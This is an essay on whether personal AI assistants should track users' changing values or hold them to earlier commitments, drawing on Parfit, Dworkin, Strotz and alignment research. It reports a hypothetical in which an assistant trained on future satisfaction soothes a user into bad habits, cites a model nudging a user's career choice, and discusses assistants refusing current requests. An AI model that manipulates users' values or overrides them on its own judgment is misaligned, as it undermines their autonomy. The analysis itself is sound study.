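# Should AI assistants follow their users' values as those values change over the years?

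## What it means for a user's values to change

A personal AI assistant answers questions and carries out tasks for one person, often using what it has stored from earlier conversations. If it serves the same person for years, that person's values will probably change, and the assistant may be part of the reason. Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people want, has mostly assumed that what a person wants is fixed. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on how people and AI systems interact over months, observes that most techniques for modelling users of language models still leave out changing preferences, although people's larger goals shift with age, personality and circumstances.

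*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant cannot obey both of her instructions.

Carroll and colleagues, who built a formal model of changing preferences around such cases, then alter the story so that training has rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about her diet, so it goes along with her bad habits. Alice ends up sincerely content. The assistant has done well by her final values, though the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

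It is easy to side with the diet in both versions because they are about meals. A change that happens over years is harder to judge. Suppose that Alice is devout at thirty. She asks the assistant to keep her Sundays free for church, to send the church a tenth of her income, and to hold her to this if she ever tries to stop. Over the next ten years she moves to another city, marries outside the faith, reads a good deal, and discusses many of her doubts with the assistant. At forty she no longer believes, and she asks it to cancel the donations. She is calm and has thought about it. Her politics could change in the same way, as could her commitment to a medical career that she once meant to put before everything else.

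### Preferences, values and commitments

A preference is a ranking of options that a person states or shows in a choice, as when Alice picks a burger over a salad. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a thin notion because it leaves out why one option beats another. A value is a lasting view of what matters, and many preferences derive from it. Because Alice values her health, she usually prefers salad to burgers, stairs to lifts and an early night to a late one. A single order of fast food is poor evidence that her values have changed, since she may care about her health as much as before and still want a burger. If she had stopped caring, she would probably also stop taking the stairs and going to bed early.

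A commitment is a decision meant to govern one's later choices even if one's wishes change. Alice's first instruction was a commitment. She told the assistant what she wanted to eat, but she also foresaw that she would ask for something else and told it what to do then. So the assistant cannot simply treat the later request as newer information that replaces the first instruction, because that instruction already covered the later request.

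People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) mentions people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they did not. It uses a separate term, "preference-change preferences", for views about how preferences change. For example, Alice might be glad to lose her taste for burgers but still object if somebody used subliminal messages to change it.

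The desire a person endorses on reflection, through a meta-preference, may not always be the one that should prevail. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, recounts an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, and she also wishes that she had no such disobedient wants. Her higher-order wish is the one to distrust, since her reluctance to wash the dishes looks more like her own. Franklin and colleagues make the milder point that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

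### How people change

Sometimes a person's preferences change only because they have learned something new. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) describes someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until they learn that the one on the left has won. They now want the left ticket, but their underlying preference for a winning ticket has not changed. Strohmaier and Messerli call this derived change, and contrast it with fundamental change, which is a change in a preference that does not rest on any other preference. If Alice's doctor tells her that the alarming blood test belonged to another patient, her new interest in burgers may be a derived change.

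Some economists have tried to treat every change this way. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that basic tastes are stable and the same for everybody. On their account, a heroin addict has a constant demand for "euphoria", which past use has made harder to produce. If they were right, an assistant would only need to keep its facts up to date. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that heroin interferes with the brain, where people's preferences reside, so it would be surprising if it left them all untouched. The extra assumptions needed to keep tastes constant can also be as ad hoc as a change of taste would be. These objections seem right, though the line between learning new facts and changing one's values is blurrier than the lottery tickets suggest. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that one believer may obey God in order to do good, while another does good in order to obey God. If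 both lose their belief, the first still wants to do good and the second no longer has a reason to, but the cancelled donation looks the same in either case.

Reflection can change people's values without any new facts. Suppose Alice thinks over her diet rule one weekend and decides it had more to do with shame than health. This is one of the clearest examples of legitimate change, meaning change reached by a process that gives the new values authority.

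In one of Strohmaier and Messerli's examples, an outgoing person gets a letter about the death of someone they loved and no longer wants company. The letter contains information, but unlike the news about the lottery ticket, it changes who they are. Most life events seem to do much less. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants keep up with users whose preferences change, reports a 13-week study of 160 people in which 17.5% of events were followed by marked shifts in at least two of six related preferences.

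People also change themselves on purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention practising an art form to appreciate it better, and Alice might take a cooking course in the hope of coming to like vegetables. This can look much like adaptation to poor options, which the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Alice would be adapting in this way if she moved somewhere with no decent greengrocer and came to think that fresh food is overrated. In both cases she fits her tastes to her circumstances. Colburn argues that the difference is that adaptation is covert, because it depends on an explanation that the person must be unaware of. Someone who plans her own character can say exactly what she is doing, but the fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour while admitting that he thinks so only because they are out of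 reach.

Sometimes what a user wants changes only briefly. After a bad day, Alice wants a burger late at night, but by morning she will regret eating it. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) considers a smoker who asks a friend never to hand over cigarettes, however much he begs. Parfit thinks the friend may ignore the begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment, as extraordinary temptation clouded Odysseus's at the mast. But when a person's ideals have really changed and nothing clouds their judgment, most of us believe they can release others from promises made to them.

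Values can also change through influence. An advertisement or a friend who loves steakhouses can change what Alice likes, and an assistant might too. *Model vs. User* (2026) reproduces part of a conversation in which a user with a stable job asks Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, whether to leave for something more independent and less predictable. The model first answers that it depends on the user's priorities. Some turns later, when the user lays out the two options evenly, it favors independence, though less so once the user brings up money again. This is a single run of an old model, and it does not show that anybody's values changed. But ten years of career conversations with an assistant that leans this way could plausibly leave Alice with priorities she would not have reached otherwise. The baseline is her values as they would have developed without the system's influence,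 and an induced change is one that would not have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing.

Franklin and colleagues called for a field of study, Preference Science, that would address such questions by drawing on psychology, economics, philosophy, law and computer science. In their provisional framework, a person's preferences are shaped by what they do, what they are able to do, and the surroundings in which they choose. Behaviour can shape preferences as well as follow from them, since people often do a thing first and come to like it afterwards. An assistant could therefore change Alice's preferences without arguing with her. If it puts the burger place at the top of the list and fills in her card details, she may order more often and come to like the food more. The framework explains how preferences change,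 but to separate permissible change from manipulation, Franklin and colleagues rely heavily on people's own preferences about how they change. Those preferences also have a history, as in the case of Friedman's dishwasher.

An assistant told "order me a burger" cannot tell from those words which of these things has happened. The same difficulty arises in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral preferences shift between sessions. Some participants relied on fewer features of the cases in later sessions. They may have stopped thinking through everything in front of them, in which case an AI system should ignore the change, or they may have worked out what they thought, in which case it should follow the change.

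### Earlier and later selves

Even a complete history of the change would leave open how much say the earlier Alice should have. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes the direct psychological connections that link Alice at forty to Alice at thirty: she remembers things she did then, acts on intentions she formed then, and still has some of the same beliefs and desires. He calls this connectedness, and it comes in degrees. He counts it as strong if there are at least half as many connections as nearly everybody has over any day. Alice today is strongly connected to Alice yesterday, who was strongly connected to Alice the day before, and so on, but she is not strongly connected to herself twenty years ago. Parfit calls the overlapping chain continuity, and on his account it makes her one person throughout. In the 1973 essay, he had argued that if a relation that matters morally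 holds to a lesser degree, it becomes more plausible that it matters less, so a commitment may bind a much-changed later self weakly or not at all. He thought his view supports this conclusion without entailing it. But if the devout Alice is in some sense a different person, the assistant may owe something to *her*, and Alice at forty may be in no position to waive it. If all of Alice's stages were equally and simply her, the ordinary rule that people of sound mind can take back their own instructions would go a long way towards settling the matter. Perhaps it still does when Alice wants a burger only a week after her promise.

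### The assistant's position, and five answers

People mostly manage to help friends whose values have changed acceptably well without a theory, which Carroll and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. But an assistant may deal with Alice every day for years, and it can retrieve her instruction word for word long after a friend would have forgotten it or tactfully let it drop. Such exact recall favors the values she held when she gave the instruction. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system which learns only from a person's past preferences gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones, and that anchoring people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would help them grow.

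An assistant also acts on Alice's behalf, which can make its refusals harder to get around. She can fetch the burger herself if a friend won't, but that is harder if the assistant runs her orders, calendar and payments. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) argues that an assistant that suggests email replies and makes dinner reservations takes over steps through which people pursue their goals, and so becomes part of the setting in which they maintain a sense of self. Friends influence each other all the time too, but a friend would gain little by telling Alice not to worry about her health, whereas training that rewards her satisfaction would reward an assistant for telling her the same thing.

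The question of what the assistant should do has five main answers. Under Tracking, the assistant serves whatever the user values now, so it orders the burger and cancels the donations. Under Holding, an earlier commitment has authority over a later, conflicting wish, so the assistant does neither. Under Resisting, the assistant tries not to cause changes in the user's values, and it disregards or tries to undo any that it has caused. A fourth answer is to weigh the values of all of Alice's past, present and anticipated selves, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes for rational choice in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop looking for the right set of preferences and have the assistant meet a standard of good assistance, which includes letting people's values grow without manipulating them.

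## The case for following the user's current values

Tracking is close to how people already treat competent adults. A bank or a travel agent acts on a customer's latest instruction without asking what the customer wanted ten years ago. Other arguments for tracking are that it respects consent, that desires no longer count once people drop them, that people learn things over the years that their earlier selves didn't know, and that an assistant gains power by refusing to track. Some of these arguments are stronger than others, and they work much better for Alice's donations than for her burger.

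### Consent

An assistant may spend Alice's money or run her calendar only because she lets it, and that permission lasts only until she withdraws it. Only Alice as she is now can withdraw or renew it. Nobody can ask Alice at thirty what she meant by an instruction, or whether she would change it if she knew about the marriage and the move to another city. So when Alice at forty tells the assistant to stop paying the church, it no longer has permission to make those payments.

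Permission can remain valid after it is given. A surgeon operates on an unconscious patient because the patient agreed to it that morning, and an executor carries out the will of someone who has died. A defender of Tracking can accept both cases, since neither involves a competent person who objects at the time. (Philosophers disagree about people with dementia, who may object without being competent to.) Alice's case is harder because she foresaw her own objection and told the assistant to ignore it. Precommitment raises the question of whether people can give up the power to withdraw consent, and the argument from consent assumes that they cannot.

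Promises to other people are different because they are meant to hold even if the promiser loses interest. If Alice pledged a tenth of her income to her congregation, and the congregation relied on that pledge to hire a caretaker, losing her faith does not cancel its claim. But this is a debt she has now, so an assistant can take account of it, as it would her rent, without following her earlier values. It should remind her of the pledge before it stops the payments.

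### Desires that people have dropped

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt imagines a six-year-old boy who decides he wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Hardly anyone thinks the boy's parents, or the man he becomes, should give this wish any weight if he has lost interest by then.

The example of the six-year-old is too easy, because a child is a poor authority on what to do at fifty. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2006) gives a version without a child. All his life, a man wants rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before the party his taste changes to easy listening. It would still be a mistake to insist on rock and roll. Brandt came to think that such cases refute any theory on which a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Heathwood thinks the theory can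 avoid this problem if a desire counts as satisfied only when the person gets the thing while still wanting it.

This deals with the user's past values, but it is not quite an argument for Tracking. Heathwood also considers someone who wants pushpin, a simple game, for one more day and will want poetry for the rest of their life. Giving them pushpin for good would not be kind. On this view, the desires that matter are the ones people have when they get the thing. If Alice orders a burger that arrives in twenty minutes, her desires will be nearly the same at both times. But if she asks for help in leaving medicine, the assistant would have to consider what she will want years later.

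Birthday parties are also an easy case because, as Parfit points out, some desires are conditional on our still having them. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants this only if they still feel like swimming then, and many wishes for enjoyment are similar. Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines that he has worked for fifty years to save Venice and paid regularly into a fund for it. He wants the city to survive, and wants to be one of its saviours, whether or not he goes on caring. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If his desires counted equally no matter when in his life he had them, and counted for more the longer he held them, he might have to keep paying in old age for something he no longer wants.

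Alice's donations are like the payments for Venice, since she asked the assistant to continue them even if she tried to stop. Parfit distinguishes two ways of losing such a desire. Sometimes people change their minds about what is worth wanting. Alice supported the church because she believed in God, and now that she rejects that belief, she can rationally ignore the desire that rested on it. She can't give ideals she now thinks mistaken the same standing as her current ones, just as she can't sincerely say that something is true but that she doesn't believe it. Other times, people just come to care about something else. From age seven to twenty-four, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to prefer something else. He lost the desire without coming to think any less of poetry. He says most people would find it hard to believe that his old desire gives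 him a strong reason to write poems now.

This last step rests on an intuition that not all philosophers share. Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, argues that satisfying a desire someone no longer has can still be good for them. *Past Desires and Well-being* holds that anyone who explains well-being by desires must deny this, even for unconditional desires. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, gives perhaps the most awkward example for Tracking: people who want to give money to Oxfam in the future even if selfishness has by then made them unwilling. It makes sense to speak of fulfilling that wish after they have dropped it. But Rønnow-Rasmussen also describes Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and does not mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale and now mildly favors one. If only the strength of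 her preferences counted, Tom should keep the house for her sake, even though she no longer wants him to. Rønnow-Rasmussen suspects that many people would reject this, because she would suffer a real frustration now in order to satisfy a preference she no longer has.

Tracking can accommodate wishes about what happens after one's death, which most people think count although nobody is left to hold them. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, argues that someone who dismisses abandoned desires, as Parfit does, can consistently care about what happens to people's desires after they die, though he doubts that Parfit is right to dismiss abandoned desires. One difference between the two cases is that the dead did not change their minds. If Alice leaves instructions for her funeral and still wants them followed when she dies, they express her latest values, and a tracking assistant can carry them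 out. If she wrote them as a believer and has since lost her faith, the assistant should ask her about them while it can.

In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom takes the view most opposed to Tracking here. He argues that if satisfying desires matters at all, a desire counts in proportion to how long someone holds it. In his example, two people live for two hours each. One wants a certain wall to be yellow the whole time, and the other wants it blue for an hour and then green. Somebody paints the wall long after both are dead. Bostrom thinks it should be yellow, because blue or green would satisfy a desire held for only half a life. This is plausible, but the example has no living person who says what she wants and has to put up with the result, and that is what matters most for an assistant. And if Alice lost her faith at eighty instead of forty, his principle would tend to favor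 continuing the donations, much as in the Venice case.

Bostrom also argues from special relativity, in which observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first. If only a person's most recent desire counted, someone could escape an obligation to them by traveling fast enough. Perhaps this shows that recency is not a basic ethical fact. The argument is not a problem for an assistant that follows the latest instruction it has received, since all observers agree on the order in which messages arrive at one place. Bostrom also accepts that there are often practical reasons to favor recent desires.

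The argument from dropped desires has a bigger gap. Parfit asks what it is rational for a person to do, and each person has to act on the values they have. But the assistant is not Alice, so it could serve her old values without any of the incoherence she would fall into by doing so. "Alice has no reason to keep donating" implies "the assistant should stop the donations" only if an assistant should act on its user's reasons as the user now sees them. That premise needs separate support, such as consent or the worry about power.

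### What later selves have learned

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine that they could become vampires. They cannot know what being a vampire is like until they become one, and becoming one would change what they care about. Paul thinks some ordinary choices, such as whether to have a first child, are similar. People cannot work out beforehand how good the new life would be for them, because they have not experienced it and their preferences will be different once they have.

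When Alice at thirty told the assistant to hold her to the donations, she had never lived as an adult without her faith, so she was judging a life she knew only from outside. Alice at forty has lived both ways. If people can judge a life better once they have lived it, the assistant should listen to Alice at forty. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* supports a related claim about welfare, that how well a life goes for people depends on how they feel about it while leading it, not on how they would have felt about it if they had never led it.

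However, Paul's argument does not show that later selves are wiser. If every new vampire is delighted, that may be because the life is good, or because becoming a vampire makes people like being vampires. Alice at forty may have forgotten what prayer was like when she believed in it. Parfit mentions poets whose selections of their own poems get worse with each edition, and he sees no general reason to expect improvement rather than decline. In the burger case, Alice has hardly learned anything, since at midnight she knows nothing about burgers that she did not know at breakfast.

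Parfit offers a good argument against giving the two Alices an equal say when neither is clearly wiser, though he makes it about a person's own reasoning. If Alice should doubt her values merely because she happens to hold them now, she should also doubt them because *she* happens to hold them. She would then have to give equal weight to the values of every well-informed and rational person, so a neighbor who never believed would have as much say over her income as Alice at thirty.

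The possibility that users change their values because they have learned something is a reason against an assistant that lags behind them. In the model of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the assistant updates its picture of a person's values at each step by keeping a share 1 − λ of the old picture and adding a share λ of their current values. The person, meanwhile, moves towards the assistant's picture by a fraction α of the gap between them. Suppose that λ is 0.1 and that Alice's values change all at once. If her new values then stayed fixed, the old ones would still make up more than half of the assistant's picture six steps later (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). But during those steps the assistant would be pulling her back towards her old values. A strong enough pull could produce lock-in, where a system keeps a person at values they would otherwise have left. These equations are assumptions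 about how assistants influence people, and no one measured α in a real user. Raising λ would reduce the lag, but an assistant that rewrote its picture after every conversation could mistake one bad evening for a change in values. The model leaves out this risk because it assumes that the assistant observes the user's values directly.

### Aspiration and temptation

Tracking works least well for people who are partway through a change. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about how people acquire values. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class hoping to learn to love classical music. The student can say only vaguely what she would gain, and she may have to promise herself a treat to get through a symphony. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", because she acts for the sake of a value that she expects to grasp properly only later.

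If Alice were this student, an assistant that served her present tastes would find her something easier to listen to every time she lost patience. A defender of Tracking can reply that her wish to love classical music is a current meta-preference, so the assistant should play the symphony. That seems right, but an aspirant also needs teachers to correct her, because she understands the value too poorly to direct her own progress. An assistant that takes all its direction from her present view can do little of this correcting. If she says after two weeks that she has had enough, she may have discovered that this music is not for her, or she may only have reached the dull stretch that most learners reach.

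A person who gives in to temptation temporarily acts against a value they already have. Parfit describes deciding to rip a plaster off his leg in five minutes' time, then easing it off hair by hair when the moment comes. His view of pain has not changed, but he reverses his plan because he gives extra weight to what is immediate, a tendency called present bias. Many people regret having this tendency, and Parfit allows that a theory based on present aims may discount desires that a person wishes they did not have.

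A defender of Tracking can therefore say that Alice's values didn't change at midnight. She still cares about her health, so an assistant that serves her values could treat the request for a burger as a lapse. The defender then doesn't have to endorse every craving. But this also lets the assistant overrule what Alice says based on what it thinks she values, which many people wanted Tracking to prevent.

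### Power over the user

When an assistant refuses Alice's request because it conflicts with her earlier values, someone has to decide which of her old statements count, what they cover and whether their conditions still hold. Her earlier self cannot correct a misreading. In practice, the assistant, and ultimately the company that trained it, makes these decisions, and Alice has to live with the result.

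The argument from power does not depend on Alice being right, or even on the burger being good for her. Parfit holds that when we decide what would be best for someone, we should weigh all parts of their life equally and give their present desires no extra weight. But he also accepts that forcing people to do what is best for them may be wrong, because it infringes their autonomy. I think this argument would be the most robust of the four if it didn't face the objection that Alice set up the refusal herself.

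*The Just Soul* (2014) bears on that objection. It argues that even if morality treats a person's day self and night self as separate, each is permitted to coerce and restrain the other far more often than two different people are, because the two selves are physically, psychologically and narratively continuous. This would help explain why Alice may throw out the biscuits in the morning to stop herself from eating them in the evening. But an assistant is not continuous with either self, so it would need Alice's permission in the morning to restrain her in the evening. Whether she can give that permission depends again on whether she can sign away her power to change her mind.

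Some refusals also give the assistant more power over Alice than others. If it refuses to order a burger, she can buy one herself, but if it refuses to cancel her donations, it keeps taking a tenth of her income. Obeying her would not remove the assistant's power, because it could shape her wishes before following them.

### Before the assistant orders the food

The donations are the easier case. Alice is calm, has thought about the matter for years, and now rejects the belief that led her to donate. A tracking assistant has little left to find out, unless it did much to cause her loss of faith. It should mention any pledge that others rely on and then cancel the donations.

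The burger case has lower stakes but is more uncertain, because the order alone does not show whether Alice wants to abolish her rule, has learned something new or is only tired. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is unclear what aligning an AI system with a person's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict across contexts. Alice's preferences at breakfast conflict with her preferences at midnight. Her history can help here. Heathwood gives dropped desires no weight of their own, but he notes that past desires are often a decent guide to what someone wants now or will want later.

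An assistant that looked into all of this before every meal would be very annoying, but it could learn most of what it needs by asking whether she wants to drop the rule or only to have a burger tonight. If she wants to drop it, a tracking assistant orders the food and stops bringing up her diet. If she wants only tonight's burger, then by her own account her values have not changed, and Tracking gives no clear answer, since one burger is compatible with caring about her health. A defender who worries most about power would have the assistant place the order and ask her about the rule again in the morning.

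## The case for holding users to earlier commitments

The argument from consent assumes that people cannot give up the power to change their minds, but Ulysses seems to do so in the *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. They do so when he begs, and hardly anyone thinks they wronged him.

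The philosopher Jon Elster made this scene the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). By his definition, as reported in Verbeek (2007), people bind themselves when they do something now that leaves them with fewer options later. Elster doubted that anyone can choose against their own preference, so he thought Ulysses needed the rope. If Ulysses will prefer the Sirens once he hears them, a private resolution to sail on is useless. An assistant could bind Alice in a similar way, though more loosely, since she can still phone the restaurant.

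In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay on self-binding, Pelc (2026) starts from a question he asks his graduate students: how does the crew know which Ulysses to trust? The crew can tell fairly easily, because the earlier Ulysses is calm and forewarned and the later one is listening to the Sirens' song. It is harder to say why an earlier self should have authority when the later one is calm too.

### Plans that a later self will reverse

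*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) gave economists their account of the problem. Strotz imagines someone who plans how much to consume at each future date. At time τ, the value of a plan is the sum, over all dates t, of λ(t − τ) × u(t), where u(t) is how good date t would be in itself and λ is a weight that depends only on how far away that date is. Strotz showed that people who keep reconsidering such a plan are sure to stick to it only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion with each further day, so that λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. Otherwise, they will generally abandon their plans, even if everything turns out as they expected.

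Suppose a burger is worth 6 to Alice on the evening she eats it, and skipping it is worth 10 to her the next day, when she feels better. Suppose also that she weights anything d days away by 1/(1 + d).

| When Alice compares them | Burger | Skipping it | She prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days before | 6/3 = 2.0 | 10/4 = 2.5 | skip it |
| One day before | 6/2 = 3.0 | 10/3 = 3.3 | skip it |
| That evening | 6/1 = 6.0 | 10/2 = 5.0 | order it |

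The 6 and the 10 are the same in every row, so her view of burgers and of health never changes. She switches because the burger is near. Solving 6/(1 + d) = 10/(2 + d) gives d = 0.5, so she changes her mind half a day before the meal. If each day of delay instead reduced the weight by a fifth, the ratio of skipping's value to the burger's would always be 8 to 6, and she would never switch.

Strotz thought that people who foresee changing their minds can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for their future self. Or they can choose the best plan among those they will follow, as Alice would if she stopped buying salad for Fridays because she always orders in. Strotz had his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, though this meant giving up interest.

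He explained that people do not precommit more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, so they give something up to keep their options open. In his model, people reverse their plans without learning anything new and without any unexpected change in their tastes. Alice's loss of faith was unexpected, and she learned a good deal before it happened. His account is therefore a reason to hold her to her diet, but it gives almost no reason to hold her to her church donations.

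Even for the diet, Strotz doubted that economics could settle which self should win. He called a person over time "an infinity of individuals" and compared the problem to weighing the interests of different people. He suggested letting people bind themselves as long as the binding starts a couple of years later. Someone who decides today how to divide their income between two distant years has no immediate pleasure at stake, unlike someone who sells themselves into bondage for a pleasure today. Alice needs a much shorter delay, since by the numbers in the table, a diet rule she makes at breakfast for the following evening is already free of the bias.

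### Intentions and the unity of a person

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that an earlier decision has some authority even when nothing forces the person to keep it. In his account, an intention is more than a strong desire because it settles a question and lets people build other plans on the answer. People have little time to deliberate, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. If Alice agreed to meet a friend at seven and then reopened the question every half hour, neither of them could rely on the plan. So a rational person doesn't readily reconsider an intention, although new information or a serious problem can be a reason to do so.

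An assistant could weaken Alice's resolve just by being considerate. If it asked her before each meal whether she still wanted her rule, it would keep reopening a question she had deliberately settled.

In a later essay, *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman suggested a test for cases of temptation. It can be rational for a person to stick to a plan against their present preference if they would later be glad they did and would regret having given in. Alice's plan to avoid the burger passes this test, because she would regret eating it by the next morning. The test does not support holding her to the donations, because if she went on paying until she was fifty, she would most likely regret ten years of supporting a church she did not believe in.

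Christine Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), a Kantian reply to Parfit's account of personal identity, argues that people have to treat their earlier and later selves as one agent because they have to act. Alice has one body, so when her desires conflict she has to settle the conflict as a single agent. Nearly everything worth doing also takes time, and she cannot start on a career or a friendship without regarding the person who will carry it on as herself. On this view, Alice at forty should treat the promise she made at thirty as her own, however much she has changed.

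Anomaly (2008) argues in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that Kantian replies to Parfit fail. But even if Korsgaard is right, Alice's earlier decision does not necessarily take priority. At forty, she also has to act as one agent, and she can do so by admitting that the promise was hers and taking it back. People often revoke their own decisions without disowning their earlier selves.

### The Russian nobleman

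Parfit gives the most striking example in favor of Holding. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks for her consent as only his corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask for it, and Parfit thinks that she might plausibly feel bound to refuse.

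The words "even if I beg you" do not by themselves prevent the husband from later releasing his wife from her promise. Parfit compares them to a general's order to attack at dawn and disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, his troops should retreat. Likewise, a person of sound mind can release someone from a promise made to him. The wife can think her husband unable to release her only if she believes that she made her promise to someone else, a young man who is in some sense gone and, like a friend who has died, can no longer release her.

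Unlike Strotz's argument, this one would apply to Alice's loss of faith. The more deeply she has changed, the more plausible it is that the assistant made its promise to a person who can no longer waive it. But Parfit also mentions the objection that people can bind only their present selves, and that objection also gets stronger the more she changes. If Alice at forty is a new self, then the devout Alice promised away somebody else's salary. The Russian has a similar problem, because he will receive the land only later. The argument works only if the later self is different enough that he cannot release his wife from the promise, yet close enough that the young man could dispose of his property.

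Parfit adds that the story is partly about the wife's feelings. She loves the young man she married, not the cynical landowner he became. An assistant seems to have no comparable reason to side with the user's earlier self.

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard criticizes the young man in the story for treating his future opinions as an obstacle to get around, when they might be conclusions he will reach for reasons. On her account, this is a failure of the unity that people need in order to act. That is a fair criticism of someone who expects to reconsider, but it seems less fair to someone who expects to be drunk, exhausted or in the grip of a craving.

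### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors have had to decide such cases. An advance directive is an instruction that a competent person leaves for a time when they can no longer make medical decisions. Some people use one to refuse life-prolonging treatment if they develop dementia, and some of them later seem content and show every sign of wanting to live.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asks why anyone should respect choices that are bad for the people who make them. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. On that view, an advance directive would have little force, because the person who wrote it had never lived with dementia. Dworkin prefers a different answer, that autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. A competent person may care a great deal about how their life ends, so he thinks their right to autonomy covers decisions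 about a time when they are no longer competent. He calls this precedent autonomy.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a strikingly happy woman with Alzheimer's disease. Suppose that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Dworkin thinks her doctors should withhold them. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from critical interests in having what one values come about, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. There is no point in satisfying a grown woman's childhood interest in playing with dolls, but a sailor who cared about his wooden boat has an interest in its preservation even after he dies. Dworkin thinks Margo's interest in avoiding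 what she saw as the indignity of dementia is like the sailor's, and that she still has it although she no longer understands it.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that whoever decides for Margo can affect only her present and future, so they should go by her current interests. She also questioned whether someone whose psychology has changed so drastically is still the person who signed. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), Dresser adds that the signer may be wrong. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how badly an illness or injury would affect them, and many who acquire a disability adjust to it better than they would have guessed.

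In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes Dworkin's view that patients like Margo have lost the capacity for autonomy and can no longer form new critical interests. Jaworska distinguishes the ability to value things from the ability to act effectively on one's values. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to organise a visit from her family but still care about them and believe she is right to. She may once have refused treatment because she put independence above everything else. If she has lost that commitment but still values her family, Jaworska thinks her carers should follow her current values and help her act on them where she can't do so alone.

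The dispute continues, and Shelton and Geppert (2025) have defended their own work against the charge that it avoids the central conflict. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues, against Dworkin, that patients with dementia keep some right to make their own choices because doing so gives them a sense of liberty. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, takes a middle position, using less dramatic cases. Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia, happily gives away heirlooms she once wanted to keep in the family. Franklin-Hall thinks the old value still bears on her interests if she can no longer understand what it was and why she held it, because then she has not revised it. The value no longer bears on her interests if she can still reflect on it and has let it go.

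By that standard, Alice's religious values have lapsed, because she remembers what she believed and can say why she stopped. Dworkin would agree, even though he gives past decisions more authority than almost anyone else in the debate. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one out of weakness. After an accident, the man needs a transfusion to live and pleads for it. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow, because a competent person's plea is a new exercise of autonomy. They should refuse only if the accident has deranged him and he would be appalled once he recovered.

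The dementia cases support holding people to earlier decisions after they have lost the capacity to make new ones, but Alice still has that capacity. Nor do the cases clearly support refusing the burger. Dworkin thinks that giving in to a great temptation can still be autonomous, whereas Parfit compares it to the begging of his smoker, which a friend may ignore. Dworkin's view seems closer to the truth here. A midnight craving is very different from derangement, and an assistant that treated it as incapacity could justify overruling almost any choice.

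### Tyranny, error and the rowers

One stage of Alice's life may tyrannise the others whether or not she can bind her later selves. She makes the diet rule after a good breakfast, and has to live with it when she is hungrier. When she eats the burger at midnight, she leaves the consequences to herself in the morning. Strotz imagines a family of brothers who live off an estate. The eldest controls the money, and each year he dies and the next one takes over. Each can tie up the estate in a trust or spend heavily on his favorites, and the others have to live with either decision. The worry about tyranny is therefore mostly about how much a commitment takes from later selves and for how long. By that measure, the donations are a much heavier burden than the diet rule.

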